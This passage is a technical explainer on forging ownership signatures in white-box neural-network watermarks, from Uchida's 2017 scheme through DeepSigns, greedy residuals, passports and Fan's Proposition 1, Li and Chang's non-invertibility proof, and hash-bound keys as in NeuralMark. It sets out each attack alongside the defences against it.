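These keys make it more useful to check the size of the projections. Their entries can only be 0, 1 or −1, so Bob can't enlarge a projection by adding a multiple of w to the key. Embedding with a direct key leaves unusually large averages, whereas in an unmarked network Bob would have only averages of ordinary size to use. In Alice's network, however, he can use the averages that she enlarged, taking the large positive ones for his 1s and the large negative ones for his 0s. If her signature is all ones, as it was in the 2017 experiments, there are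 no large negative averages for his 0s, and the check might work.

An owner could also replace the matrix with a nonlinear decoder. Uchida and colleagues mention a decoder with several layers as a way to embed more bits. *RIGA* (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2019) uses a small three-layer neural network that takes the marked weights as input and outputs the signature. This network's parameters are the key, and the owner trains them together with the model.

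Bob has more power if he can freely choose such a decoder, because it can ignore the weights. He could set the last layer's multipliers to zero and write his signature into its constant terms, and the decoder would then output his signature for any model. Wang and Kerschbaum realized that their own training could produce a decoder like this if its only goal was to output the right message. They therefore also trained the decoder on weights from unmarked networks, for which it had to output random messages. They trained 500 unmarked networks for each of their three tasks.

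A verifier can expose the crude version of the trick by running Bob's decoder on a few unrelated models. To pass that test, Bob has to follow the owner's training procedure with the weights of Alice's model held fixed, so that his decoder outputs his signature for her model and something else for others. This takes more work than flipping signs, since he needs other models and has to train a small network.

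Linearity can still partly help the forger. If he leaves the decoder's early layers random, they turn w into a fixed list of numbers, and the last layer acts as a linear decoder on that list. He can flip that layer's rows as before to get his bits. Making the decoder give different bits for other models is harder, because random early layers may produce similar lists for similar networks.

Wang and Kerschbaum did not test a frozen-weight forgery, so we don't know how its difficulty compares with that of the 2019 attack. In the closest test, two owners embedded the same logo in two models with identical designs and training data. The first owner's decoder recovered only a very blurred image from the second model. This suggests that accidental matches are unlikely, but neither owner trained a decoder to claim the other's model.

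Wang and Kerschbaum argue that an owner can protect against forgery by making a cryptographic commitment to the key and timestamping it, whichever watermarking algorithm the owner uses.

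## Forging signatures for other weight and activation watermarks

Without such a commitment, how hard a watermark is to forge depends on what Bob can still choose once the model is fixed. *DICTION* (2022), which proposes its own watermark, splits white-box schemes into two steps, each with its own secret key. One key selects what to read from the model, such as certain weights. The other, the projection key, turns those numbers into bits. In the 2017 scheme, the projection key is the matrix X, and Bob forges a signature by choosing X freely. Later designs changed what the decoder reads or how it reads it, and one dropped the matrix.

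### Dither modulation: bands instead of a sign test

Li, Tondi and Barni kept the random matrix but replaced the sign test with a quantizer, which divides the number line into narrow bands and labels them alternately 0 and 1. The technique, spread-transform dither modulation, comes from media watermarking. In its textbook form, the points kΔ represent the bit 0 and the points kΔ + Δ/2 represent the bit 1, where k is any integer and Δ is a fixed spacing. The decoder finds the point closest to the projection and outputs that point's bit.

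Training needs a smooth function, so Li, Tondi and Barni used

θ(z) = e^(α sin βz) / (1 + e^(α sin βz)), with b_j = 1 if θ(Σ_i X_ji w_i) ≥ 0.5 and b_j = 0 otherwise.

Both α and β are set to 10. The decoder reads a 1 when θ(z) is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when sin βz is at least 0. The decoded bit therefore alternates between 1 and 0 in bands of z that are each π/10, or about 0.31, wide.

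This design helps Alice because training only has to move each projection into the nearest correct band, not all the way across zero. Li, Tondi and Barni embedded 1,200 bits without errors in a layer with 576 averages, where the sign test had a bit error rate of 15.67%.

The sine doesn't stop Bob, who can still choose every entry of the matrix. Flipping the signs in a row flips the sign of its projection and of the sine, which flips the bit. In the earlier example, w = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4) and the wanted bits are 1, 0, 1. Bob's three random rows have projections of −0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The sines of −4, 3 and 5 are about 0.76, 0.14 and −0.96, so the decoder reads 1, 1, 0. Bob flips the signs in the last two rows and gets 1, 0, 1.

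Reversing a row would not work against the textbook decoder, because its points lie symmetrically around zero, and z and −z give the same bit. Bob would instead add a small multiple of w to the row, as in the earlier formula, to move the projection to the nearest point with the right label, which is never more than Δ/2 away. Gradient descent also works. The gradient for row j is (θ_j − b_j) αβ cos(βz_j) w, which again points along w, but because αβ = 100, Bob needs small steps to avoid jumping over a band.

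The quantizer also makes the verifier's check on projection sizes less useful. Under the sign test, Bob's projections could be too small or too large to look genuine, but with the quantizer he only has to centre each one in its band. If w has length 1, this changes a typical key entry by about 0.013 at most, and the projections keep the sizes that a random key would give.

Li, Tondi and Barni tested fine-tuning and pruning but not forgery, so this conclusion rests on the decoder's formula.

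### DeepSigns: activations instead of weights

In *DeepSigns*, Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018) embedded the signature in a layer's activations, the numbers the layer outputs when the network processes an input. They argued that activations offer more room than weights because activations depend on both the data and the model.

Alice chooses s of the classifier's classes and some training images from those classes as trigger inputs. In the experiments, the trigger inputs made up 1% of the training data. To read the signature, the verifier runs these images through the network and averages the activations of the marked layer separately for each class. The result is a table μ with s rows and M columns, one column for each activation. The projection key is a matrix A of standard normal draws with M rows and N columns. The decoder computes

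G = σ(μA)

and reads a 1 wherever an entry of G is above 0.5 and a 0 wherever it is below, which gives N bits for each class.

Once the model is fixed, Bob can choose the classes, the images and the matrix. After he picks the images, their average activations are constants. If he uses one class, the decoder is the same as in the 2017 scheme, with μ in place of w, and he can forge any signature by reversing columns of A. He must run a few images through the network once each, but he doesn't have to train anything.

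With several classes, one column of A must produce the right bit for every class, and negating the column flips all the bits. Suppose a layer has two activations, and two classes have average activations of (2, 1) and (1, 2). The column (1, −1) gives 1 and −1, which read as bits 1 and 0. Negating it gives bits 0 and 1. If Bob wants a 1 from both classes, he needs a different column, such as (1, 1).

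In general, the forger solves s linear equations in M unknowns for each column. A solution exists for any choice of bits unless one class's average is a weighted sum of the others. With ten classes and 512 activations, there are ten equations in 512 unknowns, so the frozen-weight forgery still takes very little computation.

Bob only needs a watermark of his own that passes verification, and it can differ from Alice's. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues correctly argue that two honest owners are very unlikely to end up with the same watermark, since they would need the same initial weights, matrix, bits and trigger inputs. For dishonest users, they tested the watermark against fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting.

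In an early version of the paper, two of the three test networks also carried very short signatures, with only 4 bits per chosen class. If the verifier checked a single class, a random key would match all 4 bits about once in 16 tries, so Bob could keep drawing keys until one worked.

### Greedy residuals: no secret matrix

In *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks with Greedy Residuals*, Liu, Weng and Zhu (2021) proposed a scheme that verifies watermarks without the external data that other schemes need. They argued that without this data, an adversary can hardly cast doubt on the owner's claim by forging a watermark.

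The decoder reads the signature from the weights alone, as Chen, Tian and colleagues, in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, describe. It lists the weights of one layer in order, averages neighbouring weights to shorten the list, and arranges the results in a table W′ with one row for each bit. In each row it keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, by default half of them, and averages those. The sign of the average gives the bit:

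b_j = s(Avg(Greedy(W′_j))),

where W′_j is row j of the table and s is the threshold function from the 2017 scheme. For example, if a row is (0.6, −0.5, −0.2, −0.1), the decoder keeps 0.6 and −0.5, whose average is 0.05, and reads a 1. The average of the whole row would have been negative.

If the verifier fixes the layer, the amount of averaging and the share of entries to keep, Bob has no key to adjust. The decoder gives everyone the same bits for the same weights, so he can't make a chosen signature, such as his company's name, appear in an unchanged network. Even if he could choose among a thousand combinations of layers and settings, it would barely help him.

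Bob can still read the embedded bits and claim them as his own. Unlike in the 2017 scheme, he would then present the same signature as Alice, and the dispute would depend on where the string came from. If Alice drew it at random, as Chen and colleagues did when they rebuilt the scheme, nothing in the bits connects them to her, and Bob's claim is as credible as hers. If she used a private cryptographic key to compute it from a statement of her identity, Bob could copy the string but could not produce a statement of his own identity that yields the same bits.

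Greedy residuals resist a frozen-weight forgery of a chosen signature because they use no secret matrix. If a developer kept the greedy selection but multiplied the selected weights by a secret matrix, Bob could reverse rows again. Even without the matrix, the claim that nobody can cast doubt on ownership holds only if the signature is also tied to the owner.

Bob has another option if he is willing to edit the file. In many image classifiers, a normalization layer follows each convolution. It subtracts a stored mean from each filter's output, divides by a stored spread, multiplies by a scale factor and adds a bias. Bob can reverse the sign of every weight in a filter, of its stored mean and of its scale factor. These changes cancel out, so the network's outputs stay exactly the same, but every bit that the decoder reads from that filter alone flips. Bob needs no data to do this. However,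 he can't write an arbitrary signature, because all the bits from one filter flip together. With 64 filters and 256 bits, each filter could control four bits.

### Changing the network to carry a chosen signature

In 2023, Chen and colleagues published an attack in which Bob trains part of the network to carry his signature. They developed it against passports, the remedy Fan and colleagues had proposed, and then adapted it to the 2017 scheme, to DeepSigns and to greedy residuals.

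Bob chooses a new signature. He then inserts a small trainable block beside the marked layer, freezes most of the network, and trains the block and a few neighbouring parameters on a sample of the training data. He uses the embedding procedure of the scheme he is attacking, with the new signature as the target.

In its basic form, the block transforms the scale factors of a normalization layer. If γ is the list of scale factors, the block computes

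γ″ = W_2ᵀ LReLU(W_1ᵀ γ + b_1) + b_2 + γ.

W_1 and W_2 are trainable weight matrices, and b_1 and b_2 are trainable constants. LReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The final γ is a skip connection, which carries the original scale factors past the block and makes training easier. The middle of the block has one-eighth as many values as there are scale factors, so the block for a layer with 64 scale factors has only 1,096 parameters.

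Chen and colleagues added the block because scale factors rarely change sign when a thief trains them directly. Passing them all through a shared block gives training more ways to move a factor across zero.

To attack the 2017 scheme, Bob uses the block to transform the marked convolutional weights, and he trains those weights together with the block. To attack DeepSigns and greedy residuals, he trains only the block and the scale and bias factors of a nearby normalization layer.

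Chen and colleagues used 256-bit signatures and gave the attacker 10% of the training data. The 2017 scheme and DeepSigns protected wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Greedy residuals protected a ResNet-18 trained on Caltech-256, whose photographs are harder to classify.

| Scheme | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | New signature read correctly | Bits that differ from the owner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
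| Uchida and colleagues | 90.11% | 89.77% | 100% | 45.31% |
| DeepSigns | 91.30% | 91.15% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Greedy residuals | 54.98% | 54.37% | 100% | 49.22% |

The network lost at most 0.61 percentage points of accuracy. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the losses were 34 and 15 additional errors, too few for a customer to notice.

The last column only compares two strings that the researchers picked, because Bob chose his signature in advance and every bit came out as planned. Two independent random strings of 256 bits differ in about 128 places, with a standard deviation of 8. The DeepSigns strings differ in 96, four standard deviations fewer, so they were probably not drawn independently at random. Chen and colleagues don't explain this difference, but it doesn't affect whether the attack worked.

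### What the attack costs Bob

Bob needs data for this attack. For CIFAR-10, 10% of the training set is 5,000 labelled images. The attack on DeepSigns trained for 200 passes over the sample, processing a million images in total. Chen and colleagues also tried smaller samples and images from outside the owner's training set, but only against passports.

Adding the block changes the network's architecture, which a verifier can see by inspecting the model. This seems like a serious drawback for Bob, who would have to explain why his supposedly original network contains a component designed for forgery.

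But Bob can remove the block after training. Its input is a set of stored parameters, not an image, so its output never changes. He can compute that output once, save it as ordinary scale factors or convolutional weights, and delete the block. The verifier would then see the original architecture with different parameter values. Chen and colleagues' procedure for passports already returns only the final scale and bias factors.

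The different numbers are a bigger problem for him. Removing the block leaves him with an altered network, as an overwriting attack would, so there is no reason to expect his key to work on the copy Alice saved before the theft.

Bob has little reason to use the inserted block against the 2017 scheme and DeepSigns, because the frozen-weight forgery takes less work and gives him a stronger claim. The block would be most useful against a scheme like greedy residuals, where he has no matrix to adjust.

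The greedy-residuals result is also the hardest to interpret, because Chen and colleagues don't say which numbers they decoded the new signature from. They froze the marked convolutional layer and trained only the normalization factors after it and after the block. The published decoder reads the convolutional weights, which had not changed, so it would still give Alice's full signature. The new signature must have come from other numbers, perhaps the weights multiplied by the new scale factors. A verifier who insisted on the published decoder and the original layer would reject Bob's claim.

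### Does Alice's signature survive?

If Alice's signature is still readable after the attack, the verifier has two valid claims and can ask each side for earlier versions of the network. If it is no longer readable, the network Bob presents contains only his signature. Chen and colleagues measured how well the decoder reads the new signature, but not whether Alice's key can still recover the old one.

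For greedy residuals, Alice's signature survives because the layer was frozen. For the 2017 scheme, whether it survives depends partly on whose matrix the researchers used. If they trained the network to give the new signature under Alice's matrix, her signature is gone, because one matrix can't extract two different strings from the same weights. But Bob would not normally have her matrix. If the researchers used a new one, her signature may have partly survived.

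Earlier overwriting experiments give a rough idea of how much. Nagai and colleagues found that a second 256-bit signature spoiled 30.9% of the first in a layer with 576 averages. Judging by its position, this is probably the layer that Chen and colleagues attacked. Li and colleagues also report a large error rate after overwriting. With 30.9% of the bits wrong, Alice could still read 177 of the 256 correctly with her key. An unrelated key would match that many less than once in a billion tries, so her signature would remain strong evidence, but only if the verifier accepted partial matches.

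Bob could instead destroy her signature before forging his own. When Li, Tondi and Barni fine-tuned watermarked CIFAR-10 classifiers to recognise German traffic signs, 41.80% of the bits were wrong under the 2017 scheme and 50.78% under dither modulation. Uchida and colleagues and Fan and colleagues found far fewer errors in their fine-tuning tests. About one random key in 200 would give an error rate as low as 41.80%. Bob could then compute a counterfeit pair from the new weights, but he would need training data for the new task, and his network would do a different job.

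He can avoid both drawbacks by adding dummy neurons, extra units that change the network's structure but not its outputs. In a simple version, he gives each new unit outgoing weights of zero, so nothing it computes reaches the next layer. More elaborate versions use ordinary-looking weights whose effects cancel out. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* reports that this reduced verification to chance level for nine published schemes, without training, data or any loss of accuracy. The attack works because those schemes depend on the suspect network having the same architecture as the owner's.

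That experiment tested only removal, but Bob could follow it with a frozen-weight forgery against any scheme that lets him choose the matrix. But he would again have an altered network, and Alice would still have the original. The same paper describes a way to remove the dummy neurons and recover her signature, but it requires the original marked model.

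## Is forgery always possible when accuracy does not depend on the signature?

Each of these attacks exploits the way a particular scheme reads its signature. Fan and colleagues claim more generally, in their Proposition 1, that someone can always forge a signature if the network's accuracy does not depend on it. If that is true, no rule about keys can protect Alice, and she needs a network that works properly only with her own key. The claim goes back to research on image watermarks in the 1990s, and a later proof from the same field gives the best reason to doubt it.

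### False originals

An image watermark is a faint pattern that the owner adds to the pixels. Some detectors subtract the unmarked original from the disputed image and compare the difference with the owner's pattern. Scott Craver, Nasir Memon, Boon-Lock Yeo and Minerva Yeung attacked schemes of this kind in *Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships?* (1997). Craver's web page for the paper lists several names for the attack, including ambiguity attack, inversion attack and Craver attack.

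Ratakonda, Dugad and Ahuja describe a forgery in *Digital Image Watermarking*. Alice adds her pattern to her original image and publishes the result. Bob subtracts a pattern of his own from the published image and claims the remainder is his original.

Suppose the image has four pixels. Alice's original is (100, 120, 90, 110) and her pattern is (1, −1, 1, 1), so she publishes (101, 119, 91, 111). Bob subtracts his own pattern, (1, 1, −1, 1), from the published image to get a false original of (100, 118, 92, 110). To score a claim, the verifier subtracts the claimant's original from the image under test, multiplies the difference by the claimant's pattern pixel by pixel, and adds up the products.

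| Claimant | Image under test | Difference from the claimant's original | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Published image | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| Alice | Bob's false original | (0, −2, 2, 0) | 4 |
| Bob | Published image | (1, 1, −1, 1) | 4 |
| Bob | Alice's original | (0, 2, −2, 0) | 4 |

A pattern that neither Alice nor Bob used, (1, 1, 1, −1), scores 0 in all four tests, so the detector works. But it finds Bob's pattern in Alice's original as clearly as it finds Alice's pattern in Bob's. The verifier can't settle the dispute by asking who has a version with only one mark, because neither of them has one. Adelsbach and Sadeghi call this an authorship deadlock in *Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works*.

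The 2017 network decoder doesn't use an original, so Bob doesn't need to invent one. Ratakonda and colleagues mention a closer precedent, in which Craver and his co-authors also defeated an image scheme whose detector works without the original. They chose a pattern that was already present in the image by chance. A frozen-weight forgery does the same with a network's weights.

*Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques* (Craver, Memon and colleagues, 1998) introduced the term invertibility for this weakness. *On the Possibility of Non-invertible Watermarking Schemes* (Li and Chang, 2004) calls a scheme invertible if Bob can find a suitable mark efficiently. In a non-invertible scheme, other marks that would pass may still exist, but Bob can't find one in a reasonable time.

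Craver and colleagues proposed to make the mark depend on the original. Alice computes a hash of her original and uses it to generate her pattern. Bob then has a circular problem, because he gets his false original by subtracting his pattern but needs the false original to compute that pattern. Craver and colleagues wrote only that they "believe" some of their techniques resist the more sophisticated attacks. Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith (2003), in *Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure Against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks*, report that later researchers broke both hash-based systems with attacks faster than blind search.

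### Proposition 1, line by line

Fan and colleagues carried the idea over to networks. They describe an ownership test as four processes:

- Embedding, E, trains the network and puts the signature into it.
- The fidelity check, F, measures the network's accuracy on test data and passes if it is within ε_f of a target.
- Verification, V, applies the key to the weights and passes if the error in reading the signature is below a threshold, ε_s.
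- Inversion, I, takes a finished network and produces a new key and signature that pass V, while the network still passes F.

In their definition, a scheme is invertible if at least one inversion process exists, and non-invertible if none does.

Bob never has to run the embedding step E or show that he could have. Adelsbach and colleagues had also left embedding out of their definition for images, although the earlier definition by Craver and colleagues included it. Leaving it out suits Bob's situation, since the 2017 test requires only a key and a signature from him.

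It also covers the case where Bob makes his own pair of secret and verification keys, which an earlier definition for networks leaves out. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), which presents a watermark made of trigger images, defines a scheme as unforgeable if someone who has Alice's public verification key can't find a secret key that fits it.

Proposition 1 is that the scheme is invertible if F does not depend on the signature. This condition holds for the 2017 scheme, because a classifier's accuracy depends on its weights and the test images, and Bob's key changes neither. The proof constructs an inversion in three lines.

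First, Bob leaves the trained weights W as they are. He can always do this.

Second, he looks for the key P′ and signature B′ that minimise the detection error

D(f(W, P′), B′),

where f is the decoder and D measures how far its output is from the claimed signature. He has to end up with a signature different from Alice's. If he doesn't know hers, he can pick 256 bits at random, and the chance that he picks the same ones is 1 in 2^256.

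Third, the network still passes the fidelity check, because the weights are the same by the first line and, by the proposition's condition, the check does not depend on the new key and signature.

If Bob can choose both the key and the signature, he hardly needs to solve the optimisation in the second line. He can pick a random key and announce the bits he extracts with it as his signature, which gives an error of exactly zero. This also works for a nonlinear decoder, as long as some key gives a string other than Alice's. Proposition 1 is therefore correct for a verifier who accepts any pair of key and signature, and it covers more decoders than the algebra of the sign test does.

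The same shortcut works for trigger images. Bob can show the network any pictures he likes and declare its answers to be the secret labels. Fan and colleagues tried the harder task of assigning random labels first, then adding noise to ordinary pictures and training the noise to make the network give those labels. They scaled the noise by 0.04 so that nobody would see it. The network gave every forged picture its assigned label, and the search took about 100 seconds, or 5% of the training time. A whole classifier is far from linear, so the success of the second line here is an experimental result and doesn't follow from a formula.

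### The step the proof leaves out

An optimisation finds the smallest error available, which may still be too large to pass. To complete the proof, Fan and colleagues would have to show that some pair with B′ ≠ B satisfies

D(f(W, P′), B′) ≤ ε_s,

and that the verifier would admit that pair. With a free key this is easy. It can fail as soon as the verifier admits only some keys and signatures, and the proof doesn't deal with that case.

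The greedy-residuals scheme of Liu, Weng and Zhu is a counterexample. The network's accuracy does not depend on the signature, but once the layer and settings are fixed, everyone reads the same bits. If the verifier also requires a perfect match, no second signature can pass. Claiming Alice's own bits does not count as an inversion, because the proof requires a different signature. The 2017 scheme would behave the same way if the verifier published one matrix and required everyone to use it.

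The proposition's only condition is on the fidelity check, although Fan and colleagues might answer that they had ordinary schemes in mind, in which every claimant brings a secret key. Chen and colleagues repeat the result that way, saying that a forger can succeed against "conventional" methods as long as performance is independent of the signature.

The proof also puts no limit on how long an inversion may take. Suppose a verifier accepts a key and signature only if a fixed scrambling function produced both from a 512-bit seed. There are 2^512 seeds, and each has about a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching a given network, so about 2^256 seeds would produce counterfeit pairs that pass. The scheme therefore counts as invertible under the definition, but if Bob can only find these pairs by trying seeds, he needs around 2^256 attempts, which no computer will ever complete.

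Bob's search is hopeless here even though he has only 512 unknown bits to find, far fewer than the network has weights. Having few unknowns therefore doesn't by itself make a search easy, although Fan and colleagues give it as one reason their attack is fast.

Adelsbach and colleagues had avoided this problem in their definition for images. They rate an attack by its running time and its probability of success, and call a scheme secure if every attack that runs in polynomial time has a negligible chance of success. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They don't require every attack to fail on every image, because Bob can always guess correctly by luck. A definition based only on whether an inversion exists can't distinguish a lucky guess from a 50-second search.

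### An image scheme with a proof

Li and Chang used that kind of definition to prove that a non-invertible image watermarking scheme is possible. Their scheme needs no trusted third party, and the mark is unrelated to the original image.

Alice chooses a secret seed of m bits. A public generator expands it into a pattern W of n values, one for each pixel, and each value is either 1 or −1. She adds a faint copy to her original O and publishes

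R = O + kW, with k = 1/100.

To detect the mark, the verifier multiplies R by W, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. The mark counts as present if the total is at least n/200, which is half of what a genuine mark contributes on average. The verifier also asks for the seed and checks that the generator produces W from it.

This last check stops Bob. For an image of n pixels there are 2^n possible patterns, but Li and Chang make the seed only √n bits long, so at most 2^√n patterns are valid. With 10,000 pixels, that is at most 2^100 valid patterns out of 2^10,000. Bob can easily find a pattern that matches the published image, for instance by copying the signs of its pixel values, which Li and Chang centre on zero. But he also needs a seed that generates that pattern, and almost certainly none exists.

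The generator has to be cryptographically secure, meaning that no efficient program can tell its output from coin tosses. Li and Chang use one by Blum, Blum and Shub that repeatedly squares a number, keeps the remainder after division by N, and outputs 0 if the remainder is even and 1 if it is odd. N is the product of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. With N = 7 × 11 = 77 and a seed of 4, the numbers are 4, 16, 25 and 9, and the bits are 0, 0, 1, 1. Replacing each 0 with −1 gives the start of a pattern. The sequence then repeats, so a real N has to be very large. The generator is secure if nobody can factor N efficiently. Most cryptographers believe that factoring is this hard, but nobody has proved it.

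Li and Chang argue by contradiction. Suppose Bob has an efficient program that forges valid marks reasonably often. Then someone else could use his program to tell the generator's output from coin tosses:

1. Take a pattern W of unknown origin.
2. Draw a random image and add kW to it.
3. Run Bob's program on the result.
4. If it finds a valid pattern and its seed, answer "generator". Otherwise answer "coin tosses".

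If W came from coin tosses, the marked image almost certainly contains no valid pattern, because there are too few valid patterns for one to match by accident. Bob's program then has nothing to find, no matter how well it is designed. Li and Chang bound the chance of an accidental match by exp(−C₁n + √n), where C₁ is a positive constant. This bound approaches zero as n grows.

If W came from the generator, the image is exactly the kind of image that Bob's program can attack, say with a success rate of 1%. The procedure then outputs "generator" for at least 1% of the generator's patterns and almost never for coin tosses. Anyone who ran it often enough could tell the two sources apart, which contradicts the assumption that the generator is secure, so Bob's program can't exist.

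The proof also rules out a program that recovers Alice's own pattern and seed instead of producing a new mark. The small number of valid patterns makes an accidental match unlikely, and the security of the generator protects against an attacker working back to her seed.

### How large the image has to be

The proof describes what happens as n grows, and the constants in the paper only work for enormous images. Li and Chang treat pixel values as independent normal draws with a standard deviation of 1, so the score of an unrelated pattern has a standard deviation of about √n. For an image of a million pixels, that is 1,000, and the threshold of n/200 is 5,000, or five standard deviations. An unrelated pattern exceeds that threshold about once in 3.5 million tries, so Bob could try seeds until one worked.

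The expected number of accidental matches is at most about 2^√n × exp(−n/80,000). This bound drops below 1 only when n reaches about 3 billion, so with these constants the proof shows that non-invertible schemes can exist but doesn't guarantee protection for an ordinary photograph. Raising k to 1/10, with the threshold again at half the expected score, lowers the requirement to about 300,000 pixels, but it makes the mark ten times as strong and easier to see.

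The proof also assumes that an image's pixels are independent draws, but neighbouring pixels in a real photograph are usually similar. Li and Chang present their scheme as a theoretical result and leave its practical use to later work.

Li and Chang point out that the mark is statistically independent of the original, so Alice could choose her seed before she takes the photograph. They show that limiting which marks count as valid is enough to make a scheme non-invertible. Many researchers had thought that such a scheme must derive the mark from the original through a one-way function, as Craver and colleagues had tried to do.

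Ratakonda and colleagues had already suggested something similar, without a proof. They warned that every "flexible parameter" in the detector, anything a claimant can choose, gives a forger more freedom, and they proposed accepting only patterns from a standard generator. Adelsbach and colleagues instead treat a mark as valid only if a trusted party has approved it cryptographically. Their proof holds as long as the forger can't get that party to approve his marks.

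In Li and Chang's scheme, a published image looks the same whichever seed a claimant presents, which is what matters for Proposition 1. The image's quality does not depend on the claimant's mark, just as a classifier's accuracy does not depend on Bob's key. Yet the scheme is not invertible, so this independence is not enough to make forgery possible.

### From pixels to weights

Li and Chang's result does not cover neural networks, so what follows is an inference from it. In their scheme, a claimant presents only a single pattern. A network watermark has both a key and a signature, and the seed would have to determine both. Otherwise, Bob could still announce whatever bits he extracts with his key as his signature.

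Suppose that a public generator turns a 128-bit seed into the matrix X and a 256-bit signature, and that the verifier accepts only pairs generated this way. Alice draws a seed before training and embeds the signature in the usual way. Bob can no longer reverse the signs in a row of X, because probably no seed generates the altered matrix. He has at most 2^128 pairs to choose from, and each matches Alice's weights with a probability of about 1 in 2^256. The chance that any pair matches by accident is therefore about 1 in 2^128. Unlike in the example with 512-bit seeds, there is probably no accidental match for him to find, however much computing power he has.

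The rest of the argument would be much the same as for images. To test a pair of unknown origin, someone would train a network to carry it, then run Bob's program on the trained weights. Training is slow but takes polynomial time, which is all the argument requires.

The weak point of this argument is its estimate of the chance of an accidental match. Li and Chang calculate theirs from an assumed distribution of pixel values. Trained weights have no such simple distribution, so the figure of 1 in 2^128 depends on the assumption that the generator's output behaves as if it were truly random and unrelated to the weights. This assumption is common in cryptography and plausible here, but the result is weaker than what Li and Chang proved for images. The argument also applies only to forgeries that leave the weights frozen. Bob could still draw a valid seed of his own and retrain the network to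 carry its signature. Alice would then have to rely on her earlier copy.

*ROSE* (2022) applies the same principle to a network watermark based on trigger images. The secret key seeds a pseudorandom generator that picks the labels the network has to give, so a claimant can't choose labels to suit the network. The scheme is black-box, and its security is measured by how much work a forger would have to do. It is evidence that such a restriction can work for networks, although it isn't a version of Li and Chang's proof. For watermarks in the weights, Yao and colleagues restrict the claimant's choice with a hash.

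### Making accuracy depend on the key

Fan and colleagues' Proposition 2 states that a scheme is non-invertible if the fidelity check depends on what the claimant presents and if any forged key changes the network's accuracy by more than ε_f. The proof is a single sentence because the second condition already assumes that no forgery passes, so the result applies only if a real network meets that condition. To build such a network, they added passport layers, which compute their scale and bias factors from the layer's weights and a secret array called a passport. The wrong passport produces the wrong factors, so the network makes more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, random passports reduced accuracy to about 10%, and passports that the researchers optimised on the original training data reached at most 84% on AlexNet and 70% on ResNet-18, compared with about 91% and 95% for the genuine ones. Based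 on these results, Fan and colleagues set ε_f at 3 percentage points for AlexNet and 20 for ResNet-18. Chen and colleagues later used their inserted block to forge passports that kept accuracy within 3 points of the original in most of their CIFAR-10 tests.

Proposition 1 therefore holds for the schemes that Fan and colleagues attacked, where a claimant may bring any key and any signature, but not for every scheme whose accuracy is independent of the signature. Greedy residuals with fixed settings are a counterexample, and Li and Chang's proof makes it likely that schemes with secret keys can be exceptions too. So Alice doesn't need a network whose accuracy depends on her key, provided that the verifier limits which keys and signatures count. Later work on passports supports this. In tests in *Steganographic Passport* (2024), two designs that relied on accuracy accepted the forged signature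 in full on every combination of model and data. *CHIP* (2025) describes a later design in which the signature has to be a hash of the passport, so a forger can no longer choose the two separately.

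## Tying the key to a one-way function

A verifier can stop Bob from choosing the signature by accepting a key and signature only if the signature is the hash of the key. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of bits. Anyone can run it, and the same input always gives the same output. But nobody knows a practical way to work back from an output to an input, so cryptographers call it one-way. It also has an avalanche effect, meaning that if Bob changes even one bit of the input, about half of the output bits change, and he can't predict which.

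The rule is only a small burden on Alice. She draws her key K at random before training, computes the signature b = H(K), where H is the hash function, and embeds b in the usual way. Her signature can no longer spell her company's name, but she can hash the name along with the key. Yao and colleagues built a scheme called NeuralMark on this rule and allow for such text by setting b = H(K‖C), where C is any identifying text and ‖ joins the two inputs. They left C out of their experiments.

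### Why correcting one bit spoils the rest

Under the 2017 scheme, reversing signs in the key corrected one bit at a time. Now it also changes the target, because the target is a hash of the key. In a made-up eight-bit example, Bob's first key hashes to 10110010, but the decoder reads 10010110, so the third and sixth bits are wrong. He reverses the signs for those two bits, and the decoder now reads 10110010. But the altered key hashes to 01101011, which matches the new reading in only three places, down from six before the correction.

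Gradient descent fails for the same reason. It works only when small changes to the key have small, predictable effects on the loss. Here, a tiny change to the key barely moves the projections but replaces the whole target, so the gradient Bob computed for the old target is useless for the new one.

The forger could also choose the signature b′ first. The earlier formula gives him as many keys as he likes that extract b′ from the weights, but only about 1 in 2^256 of them also hashes to b′, and he can find such a key only by trial and error.

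### How NeuralMark embeds and checks a signature

Alice embeds a signature of n bits as follows.

1. She fills the key K with normal random draws. K has k rows and n columns, one column for each bit.
2. She computes b = H(K) with SHAKE-256, a standard hash function that can produce an output of any length.
3. She writes out the weights of one layer as a list and repeats b alongside it. She keeps the weights that line up with a 1 and discards the rest, then filters the shortened list in the same way. Yao and colleagues used four rounds for image classifiers and ten for GPT-2, a language model.
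4. She averages neighbouring weights in what remains until she has k numbers, w̃.
5. She trains the network so that the signs of w̃K give b, with the same embedding loss as in the 2017 scheme and λ = 1.

Yao and colleagues illustrate the filter with 16 weights. Alice's signature is 1010 and Bob's is 0110. After one round, each keeps eight weights, and they share four of them. After the second round, Alice has weights 1, 5, 9 and 13, and Bob has weights 3, 6, 11 and 14, so they no longer share any.

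Yao and colleagues added the filter mainly to protect against overwriting, because Bob can't easily damage weights that he can't locate. It also makes forging harder, since a new hash selects different weights, changing both the reading and the target. The averaging protects against fine-tuning and pruning. When they zeroed 80% of the marked layer, the detection rate was 99.21% with averaging and 69.92% without it.

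At a hearing, the verifier repeats the filtering and averaging on the disputed network and reads the bits. The claim passes if enough of them match b and if H(K) = b. The second check is new, and it takes a fraction of a second.

The scheme also works as an ordinary watermark. Yao and colleagues embedded signatures in 13 kinds of network and could read every bit. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 94.50% accuracy with a signature and 94.76% without one. Embedding a signature lengthened a training pass on CIFAR-100 from 23.60 to 25.19 seconds.

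### The chance that a random key passes

If Bob can't steer the hash, he can only draw a key and hope. Suppose each bit of his hash matches the reading with probability ½, independently of the others. The number of matches then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n coin tosses. If the verifier requires at least t matches, Bob passes with probability

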